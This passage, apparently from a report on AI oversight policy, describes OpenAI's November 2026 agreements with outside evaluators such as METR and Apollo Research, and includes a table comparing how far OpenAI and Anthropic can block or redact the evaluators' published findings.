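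A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined piece of work. The fear in the letter that METR's work would end therefore did not come true. Altman had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of this promise.

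| Terms | Can the company prevent publication? | What can it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR's review of the August 2026 risk report | Yes | Anything |
| Anthropic, METR from October 2026 | No | Certain sensitive details |
| OpenAI, four assessors from November 2026 | They publish independently, but it can ask for a delay | Confidential information |

The category "confidential" is broad enough that a company could use it to remove embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones. METR routinely states what a company could redact and whether it did, which gives readers some protection against this. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2 and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.
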